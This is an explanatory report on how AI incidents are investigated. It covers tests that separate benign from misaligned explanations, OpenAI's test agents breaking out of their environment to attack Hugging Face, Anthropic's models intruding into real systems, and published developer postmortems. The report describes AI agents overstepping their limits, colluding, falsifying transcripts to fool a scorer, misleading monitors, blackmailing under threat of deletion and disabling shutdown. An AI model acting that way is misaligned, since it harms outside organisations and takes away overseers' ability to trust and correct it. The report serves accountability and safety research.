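| The model was avoiding work | Fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors | The rate fell steadily with the number of errors |
| The model mistakenly thought it should leave the errors | It would sometimes recommend this when asked about the situation in the third person | It never did |
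| The model knew the user would object | It would more often choose a narrow review that missed the workaround | It never did |

They concluded that the model took shortcuts to avoid effort, but found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would disapprove. They were much less sure of the second conclusion, because the model might have recognised the review as a test, been confused by it, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up.

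The pharmacy's engineers could run similar tests. They could describe the evening to the model in a fresh conversation and ask whether the agent should use the live password. If the model reliably answers no, the agent is less likely to have misunderstood the rule. They could also let the model write its own summary of the task and see whether it leaves out the live database more often than other details.

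Alarming behaviour often turns out to have a less alarming cause. The post lists ten examples. In one, researchers told Claude Opus 4.1 that it faced deletion, and it blackmailed someone in 86% of runs. When they removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, the rate fell to 18%. In another, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped doing so once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction had priority.

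These results are good reasons not to announce a rogue AI on the day of an incident, but they do not show that every such behaviour is harmless. A model that blackmails people in 18% of runs without the instruction is still a serious problem. Better wording can stop a deliberate violation as well as a misunderstanding, so a successful change to the prompt does not by itself prove that the model was confused. The ten cases were chosen to illustrate benign explanations, so they are a poor guide to how common such explanations are.

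### Causes in training

A deployer can change the instructions and the tools, but cannot test a cause that lies in training. One of the post's ten examples came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5. Testers inserted fake search results that defamed Anthropic, and the model invented different results for the user. This looked like deception to protect Anthropic. Anthropic found that the model was treating the fake text as a prompt injection, and traced the behaviour to training that taught the model to ignore such attacks. An outsider with the transcript could have suspected this, but would have had trouble confirming it without knowing how Anthropic had trained the model.

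The AI Incident Database has a similar gap. It labels "distributional bias" as the cause of a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that better information could make this label more precise. That information might show, for example, that the developer's instructions led human raters to reward biased answers. The developer would then need to rewrite those instructions rather than collect different text.

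Work on open models shows what a proper test looks like. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* investigated a harmful behaviour that emerged in the OLMo 2 models during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. OLMo 2's developer had released versions from before and after this stage, so the researchers could tell when the behaviour appeared. They ranked the training examples by suspected influence and then ran the kind of ablation METR has in mind. They removed the top 30,000 examples or swapped their accepted and rejected answers, repeated the training, and compared the result with a model retrained on the original data.

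Only the developer can retrain a closed frontier model to test a suspected cause, and retraining may be very expensive. Searching the training data is cheaper. If a classifier finds thousands of training episodes in which an agent earned a reward after using a password it had found, the developer has good reason to suspect that those episodes contributed to the failure, but not proof, because the model might have learned the habit elsewhere. A change log narrows the search but may not establish the cause. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI knew what it had changed but could offer only a hypothesis about how the changes had combined.

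### When the logs are gone

Investigators can't establish why a model failed if nobody kept the records. As of May 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. Incidents can take more than 30 days to surface. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. If a customer's agent did something similar and nobody noticed for two months, the developer could delete its copy of the transcript about a month before anyone looked for it.

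Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store their data unless the law requires it. A hospital or bank has good reasons to want one. But if its agent causes harm, the only transcript is whatever the customer recorded, which may not include the full chain of thought or the outputs of the developer's own filters. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse.

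Because keeping everything for ever would be costly and threaten privacy, the framework recommends that companies store complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They could also keep logs for longer when the agent has access to a user's accounts, helps with financial decisions or handles content about weapons, even if nothing has gone wrong. The pharmacy would therefore suspend automatic deletion as soon as the engineer cancelled the request, and ask the developer to do the same that day.

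Some relevant details are also never logged. Screenshots from an agent that uses a web browser, for example, may not show that the user agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. The user may be the only person who knows which accounts the agent could open or which programs were on the computer. The framework suggests asking users to volunteer such details, as many ordinary programs do after a crash. Re-running the task requires the same model as well as the same files, so a developer that withdraws an old version should keep a copy that investigators can run.

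## What could outside investigators establish about the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They obtained company credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face published a timeline of the intrusion later that month. On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report, and METR published the investigation it carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The three accounts are based on different evidence, so comparing them helps show what an investigation needs.

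### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not yet know who was responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

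Small details revealed the link between the two companies. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while following up an alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. A summary such as "an AI agent stole some credentials" would have given the companies much less to compare.

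Hugging Face reconstructed the timeline's roughly 17,600 actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside computer. Accounts of the attack's length differ because they count from different points. The blogger skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying that the agents spent "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure. The recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, about four and a half days. Both figures are right, because the agents did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July, as the blogger Dubach explains. Daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, on 9 and 10 July.

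### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

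The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resemble questions on METR's general list, and OpenAI asked for the last one.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available |
| What were their instructions? | To exploit a piece of software through one specified flaw; the instructions warned that other methods would fail |
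| What did they do, and in what order? | They began exchanging messages on 8 July, looked for ways to cheat, and turned to Hugging Face in large numbers on 11 July |
| What was their reasoning? | Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help the group's research into cheating |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes; they tried to falsify transcripts to fool an automated scorer, and some gave harmful code changes innocent descriptions |
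| Did they work together? | Yes; about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes; some tasks were impossible by the permitted method, which pushed agents towards cheating |

These answers rule out some simple explanations, such as a single faulty run or an instruction that the agents misread. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. The investigators also searched for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

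### How a broader sample changed the findings

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This is a reasonable way to reconstruct a break-in, but it favours agents that took part in the final steps and can miss those that did the groundwork.

To find out how much was missing, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the writer of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts METR had covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some METR already had, by running a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. When METR repeated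 its test on the combined set, it traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them.

| | With about 285 transcripts | With about 1,300 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the relevant activity | Roughly 30% | A little over 90% |
| Organisation | The investigators were very unsure how sophisticated it was | Hundreds of agents worked on several large projects, and some assigned tasks to others |
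| Falsified records | Not discovered | At least 96 transcripts contained them |
| The recurring word "PHASEONE" | Apparently a stage of a project | The name of an agent, which its successor also used while organising much of the work |

The change came from further searching as well as more data. An automated search for deception had missed the falsified records. The investigators found them only when they followed up its results and then ran a new search specifically for tampering.

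The smaller sample nearly became the basis of the published report. In early August METR offered to use it if the report described the gaps, and OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would have taken much longer. OpenAI changed course after the second visit. A report based on the smaller sample could have described its gaps accurately and still left readers unaware that some of the transcripts were unreliable. Any incident report that relies on selected logs should therefore explain how they were selected and estimate what share of the activity they cover.

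### What was missing from the records

The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, and tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds, but estimates could be off by hours in stretches where an agent rarely saw the time. The estimates are accurate enough to put the main events in order, but not always to establish which of two agents acted first.

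The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". This was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented anyone from re-running the tasks. The incident itself is a poor substitute for a re-run because the agents influenced one another. Over 90% of a group joined the attack, but that figure does not show how often an agent working alone would have attacked anybody.

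The transcripts also left out some activity. Many had small gaps or ended early, and agents sometimes exchanged files through other services. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the internal system that the agents had been using for messages. According to METR, OpenAI said the replacement erased the earlier messages. But OpenAI writes in its own report that it preserved the old system's storage, so copies may still exist.

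Around 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, misstating what an agent ran or what the computer returned. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, but METR could not rule out better-hidden falsifications. Its automated search had missed at least one agent that the investigators already knew had falsified entries.

OpenAI's report does not mention the altered transcripts that METR found, and someone who read only that report would probably not suspect they existed. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". That sentence appears in a discussion of training, so it may refer to different runs or different logs. The omission of the altered transcripts is a good argument for letting outsiders investigate.

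Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages but made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one analysis did not make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it disguised a malicious code change. METR noticed no deliberate lying by its analysis agents, but was not confident that it would have caught any. A model from another developer might have provided a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts with it.

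It is still unclear why a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs, but does not know which. OpenAI's table of key events has no entry for that time. Other developers would want to copy a safeguard that stopped the agents, but if the cause was a crash or a routine limit, the attack was cut short by luck.

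### Scope and redactions

OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The period starts on the day a model gained administrator access to an internal system and ends on the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those reasons are defensible, but the dates exclude the first warning signs, in May, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, which is how the company finally noticed the agents.

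Several subjects were out of scope as well:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- whether it was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security breach went
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies

METR and Redwood were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. It limited the public version of the report to 30 raw excerpts from the chains of thought, although the private version had more than 100. The public version paraphrases some of the others and marks the passages whose meaning the investigators were unsure of. Readers cannot check the paraphrases against the original words.

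OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, some figures about the scale of the tests, and part of the method for estimating lost activity, citing intellectual property. According to a statement on the first page, the text notes every removal that was important to the conclusions, so readers can see where the gaps are.

### Why the agents attacked

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. When Hugging Face's timeline came out, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the answers. In its August report, OpenAI still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions.

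METR and Redwood reached a different conclusion. They told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents could produce the answer to any task before they attacked. But the agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

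The right remedy depends on the agents' motive. Keeping answers off the internet would help against agents that are looking for them, but would do little about agents that already have the answers and are trying to hide how they got them. In that case, a developer should remove impossible tasks or give agents an acceptable way to report them. OpenAI's figures suggest that impossible tasks matter. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

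METR's explanation is probably better, because it draws on the reasoning of nearly all the agents involved and accounts for why they kept going once they had the answers. Hugging Face's logs could not have shown which motive the agents had, because an agent with either motive might download the same files.

OpenAI is the only source on how the behaviour arose in training. It reviewed millions of past runs and found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. These findings are a good reason to suspect the training, but OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the rewarded episodes to see whether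 the behaviour disappeared. No outsider has published a check of the figures.

### Warnings from May onwards

The first known message between agents dates from 12 May, when one of them, during training, asked others for a missing file. OpenAI's report gives several later occasions on which staff saw signs of trouble:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not explain what the team did about it.
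- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using an internal system to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the system. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board.
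- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". It does not explain the decision of 27 June, which other developers could probably learn most from. The staff may have had no rule about agents that communicate without permission, or they may have had one and judged the activity normal for a hacking test. A company with the same problem would need to write a rule in the first case and set a clearer threshold in the second.

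OpenAI's new procedure would help in either case. If staff receive one of the more serious alerts and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

### The ten items of evidence

The table below applies the ten items to the attack. "Unknown" means that OpenAI has not published the information and that METR and Redwood did not report seeing it, though OpenAI may have it.

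| Evidence | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version and settings | Partly public; some seen by investigators only | OpenAI has disclosed that there were two models, one of them unnamed, running without the usual safety filters. It removed the agents' exact budgets and some background on the main model from METR's report |
| 2. Prompts and instructions | Gist public; exact wording probably seen by investigators only | Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt |
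| 3. Time-stamped actions | Summary public; full records seen by investigators only; most exact times unknown | OpenAI and Hugging Face published timelines of the main events |
| 4. Chain of thought | Excerpts public; the rest seen by investigators only | Thirty raw excerpts, plus paraphrases, from about 1,300 transcripts |
| 5. Tools and permissions | Mostly public | OpenAI describes the agents' tools, their shared login and the intended limits on internet access |
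| 6. Safeguards and detection | Public, but unchecked by outsiders | OpenAI describes the controls that failed and the alerts |
| 7. Recent changes | Partly public; the rest unknown | OpenAI describes trends in training and the rebuilt system, but not the training data or a full list of changes |
| 8. Staff decisions and earlier warnings | Partly public; the rest unknown | Dates and outcomes are public; the reasons for most decisions are not |
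| 9. Recurrence when re-run | Unknown | Outsiders could not run the main model |
| 10. The fix and the test of it | Public, but unchecked by outsiders | OpenAI lists many changes and some early test results |

OpenAI's early test results need more detail. The company built a new test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and scaffolding of OpenAI's commercial products. But it doesn't give the original rate or the number of runs. A hundredfold fall could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%, which would leave a developer with very different problems, particularly if it runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

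OpenAI also states that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable because many of the agents discussed their cheating openly. Other developers would need to know how many false alarms the monitor raises, because staff who receive hundreds a day may start to ignore them.

Even so, an engineer at another company could act on much of the public evidence. She could look for impossible tasks in her own tests, stop agents from sharing a login, and make sure unexpected messages between agents reach someone with the authority to halt a test. She could not judge how likely her own model is to behave the same way, because that depends on its training and how often the behaviour recurs.

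### A strong precedent, or too narrow?

METR calls the exercise an "excellent precedent", and there is a good case for that view. OpenAI let outsiders read raw reasoning from its agents while its own investigation was still under way. It raised their usage limit for its models tenfold and lifted security filters that had obstructed their analysis of hacking. When METR's sampling test exposed a large gap in the records, OpenAI confirmed the result and supplied most of the missing material, although the fuller records made the incident look worse.

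The first objection is that the company under investigation set the dates, chose the first transcripts and had the final say over what non-public information appeared. The investigation also did not cover decisions made by the company's staff. An air accident investigator would have controlled the evidence and examined the company's management.

The arrangement also depended on goodwill. Platformer describes the access as voluntary, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

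The investigators documented the agents' actions well, but their scope was too narrow to explain why OpenAI had trained a model that would act this way, or why staff let the tests continue. Six days was probably too short to answer those questions, but a second investigation could still examine them. OpenAI has kept the main model in restricted storage, so researchers could re-run the tasks in a sealed environment if the company agreed.

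## What have AI developers put in their own incident reports?

Few AI incidents lead to an outside investigation like METR's at OpenAI, so other companies usually learn only what the developer chooses to publish. Four voluntary accounts from 2025 and 2026 range from a few sentences about a chatbot's instructions to a long study with re-runs and training experiments.

### OpenAI on the GPT-4o update

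The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI explains that when it trains such updates, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often like answers that agree with them, so the new signal could favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other promising changes, including changes to the use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

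OpenAI calls this an "early assessment". It doesn't give the weight of each signal or report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery stopped.

The account of what the tests missed is firmer. OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests, asked experienced staff to try the model, and ran an A/B test, which compares versions by giving the new one to a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The A/B test was also a poor way to detect it, because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The update's training had used the same kind of feedback as a reward, so a model that had learned to flatter people would tend to score well.

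Some of the expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The update had good results, and OpenAI released it despite these impressions, which it now calls "the wrong call". OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had doubts, what they had noticed or who decided to release it.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

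Other developers could copy several of the remedies without knowing anything more about GPT-4o. They could test for sycophancy before every release, test the combined update as well as its parts, and let hands-on testers block a launch. OpenAI promised to stop a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when it had no firm numbers.

This was OpenAI's second explanation. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), came out on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the blogger Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" and compared the longer one, published three days later, to a good report on a service outage.

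### xAI on Grok's political replies

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up South Africa in replies to users who had not asked about it, including a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics. In a later post quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

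This is a believable immediate cause, since the system prompt applies to every conversation. The time is also useful to anyone comparing it with saved replies, but it may be an hour off because xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time when California was on daylight time.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said the prompt change had bypassed its review process and promised new checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. xAI also posted Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Decoder (2025).

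A developer who wanted to avoid the same failure would need to know how the change got past review. If the software allowed anyone with access to skip the review, the developer would need a technical block, but if one person had special permissions, fewer people should have them. xAI could have explained this without naming anyone. It also didn't publish the wording of the instruction or the reason for it, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

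Outsiders have only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised. The Decoder reports that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, so whatever it changed after that did not prevent a repeat. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed another directive from the prompt after that incident in July 2025. If that directive had passed the new review, stopping unauthorised edits was not enough, and reviewers also needed to test each approved change on a range of ordinary questions before it went live, which any company with a chatbot can do.

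### Anthropic on three infrastructure bugs

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. In its report of 17 September, Anthropic attributed the problem to three bugs in the systems that run its models. According to The Decoder, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system pick lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

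The first bug appeared on 5 August, according to snowan's notes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. More than five weeks later, on 12 September, Anthropic reported in its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that staff had identified the causes and put a mitigation in place for each.

Anthropic reported that its routing bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. This is the peak for one bug and one model, so readers can't use it to estimate how many of Claude's answers were worse over the whole period.

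Anthropic was slow to detect the bugs partly because they at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The bugs also overlapped, and their symptoms differed by model and hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. Suppose each kind handled a third of the requests, and a bug spoiled 16% of the answers on one of them. Only about 5% of all answers would be bad, and engineers looking at complaints from all three together would have trouble seeing what the complaints had in common. Another developer could therefore measure answer quality separately for each model and type of hardware.

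The models' names did not change during those weeks, so a company whose Claude-based product malfunctioned that August could have recorded the right model and still missed the cause. Its incident report would also have needed the exact time of each request and whether it went through Anthropic, Amazon or Google.

Anthropic also denied making Claude worse on purpose. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company as saying that it never makes its models worse because of high demand, the hour or the load on its servers. The three bugs would explain the complaints without any such policy, but outsiders can't check the denial. Anthropic added that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure, so it is unlikely to publish a similar report after every fault.

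### Anthropic on models that entered real systems

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the three by then, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

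The models were taking tests in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the test environment. Anthropic's instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it, because of what Anthropic calls "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

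In July Anthropic judged that this was closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It reversed or weakened several of its July conclusions in its next full account, published on 9 September.

| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | 141,006 test runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Incidents found | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Main explanation | Closer to an operational failure | A configuration error that exposed misaligned behaviour |
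| Mythos 5's statements that its surroundings were simulated | Evidence of what the model believed | The result of biased reasoning, and perhaps not genuine |
| A research model that stopped when it recognised a real company | A hopeful sign about newer models | Possibly luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of re-runs |

The fourth incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In the July search, an AI agent had looked for relevant runs and missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then ran the much wider search, using software to look for signs of internet access and Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Staff already knew about those four, so finding them again is a weak test of how many unknown incidents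 the search would miss. Checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, similar to METR's check at OpenAI, would be more informative.

### What the re-runs changed

The July report relied largely on the models' chains of thought. In September, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Its researchers had since returned to particular points in three of the incidents, changed what the model saw, and let it continue from there.

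The results differed by model. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in its chain of thought for about 1% of its actions. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they labelled 79% of it as real. Adding more realistic clues to the transcript made the model more likely to write that its target might be real, but had no clear effect on its actions. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when told outright in a message that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of re-runs.

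Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, acknowledged in its chain of thought that the target was a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise. It took some action against the company in about 69% of re-runs, and further evidence that the company was real hardly changed this rate. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. Clear limits might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, whereas Mythos 5 probably needed different training as well.

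A developer that tests agents could act on these findings and on Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August:

- **Write limits as instructions.** "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left the connection open. "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and may lead the model to treat real systems as fake.
- **Repeat the limits during long tasks.** A reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it was the latest message, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since.
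- **Check that the task is possible, and let the model give up.** The research model's target had shut down halfway through its test. When researchers offered it a way to end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that the target was gone.
- **Test monitors without the chain of thought.** One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. The repeated statements that everything was simulated had persuaded the monitor too.

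### A possible cause in training

Anthropic looked for a cause in training and "could not identify a single root cause", but it disclosed a choice that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not complete a task. Training for the second left out these exercises, partly because staff suspected that the exercises made the model lazy, and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, though the difference was within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

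Anthropic then tested the idea by going back to a version from midway through training and continuing with a wider range of these exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o lacked a training experiment of this kind. Anthropic's experiment supports the view that the exercises help, but the scores come from simulated scenarios graded by another model, so the effect on real incidents could be larger or smaller.

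The August post also reports that some of Anthropic's training runs had accidentally trained models on their chains of thought. To interpret the transcripts, readers need to know whether the models in these incidents were among those affected.

Most of the evidence is still private. Anthropic published a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but withheld the others, initially to protect the affected organisations. It used AI models to classify much of the material and acknowledges that staff could not check every result by hand. The day after publication, it corrected the time the package had been available from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the research model had got into from several to one.

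### Has anyone checked Anthropic's account?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provided some independent evidence on 4 August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in AISI's own cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had turned on internet access deliberately, so this kind of behaviour did not require an accidental connection, which made the July explanation look incomplete.

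Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree on why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been able to tell that they were being tested, in which case they might behave worse in ordinary use.

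METR is supposed to provide a fuller check. In September Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff could share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks and could be extended, whereas METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI.

METR had not published any findings from this investigation by early December 2026, so its findings have not changed Anthropic's account of the incidents. Preparations for the investigation did change that account, by leading to the discovery of the fourth incident. METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic's work, which readers could easily mistake for this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026)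 is based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) drew on much more private data, but it covers how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### The four accounts and the ten items of evidence

The table below covers what each developer disclosed. "Not relevant" means that the item would add little for that kind of failure.

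| Evidence | GPT-4o update | Grok's replies | Infrastructure bugs | Cybersecurity tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version and settings | The update, but not the weights of the reward signals | The Grok bot on X; no model version | Models and types of hardware | Three named models and one unnamed |
| 2. Prompts and instructions | A mention of the emergency change, without its wording | The topic of the instruction, loosely; not its wording | Not relevant | The key statements, and one transcript |
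| 3. Time-stamped actions | Days of release and reversal | Approximate time of the change | Dated timeline | Numbered actions; dates of the July review |
| 4. Chain of thought | Not relevant | None | Not relevant | Excerpts, and one transcript |
| 5. Tools and permissions | Not relevant | Nothing on who could edit the prompt | Not relevant | The unintended internet access |
| 6. Safeguards and detection | Each type of test and what it missed | A review process that someone circumvented | Reasons for slow detection | The missing safeguards, and which monitors would have worked |
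| 7. Recent changes | Some of the changes to training | One edit to the prompt | The fault behind each bug | Differences between two versions of Mythos 5 |
| 8. Staff decisions and earlier warnings | Testers' doubts and the decision to launch | Nothing beyond "unauthorized" | An admission that staff noticed too late | The choice of version; little on the misunderstanding with Irregular |
| 9. How often the behaviour recurs | No rate | No rate | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the routing bug's worst hour | Rates from many partial re-runs |
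| 10. The fix and the test of it | Reversal and planned changes; no test results | Reversal and promised checks; no test results | Mitigations, followed by monitoring | Many changes; simulated tests of newer models |

### Do developers explain engineering faults more fully?

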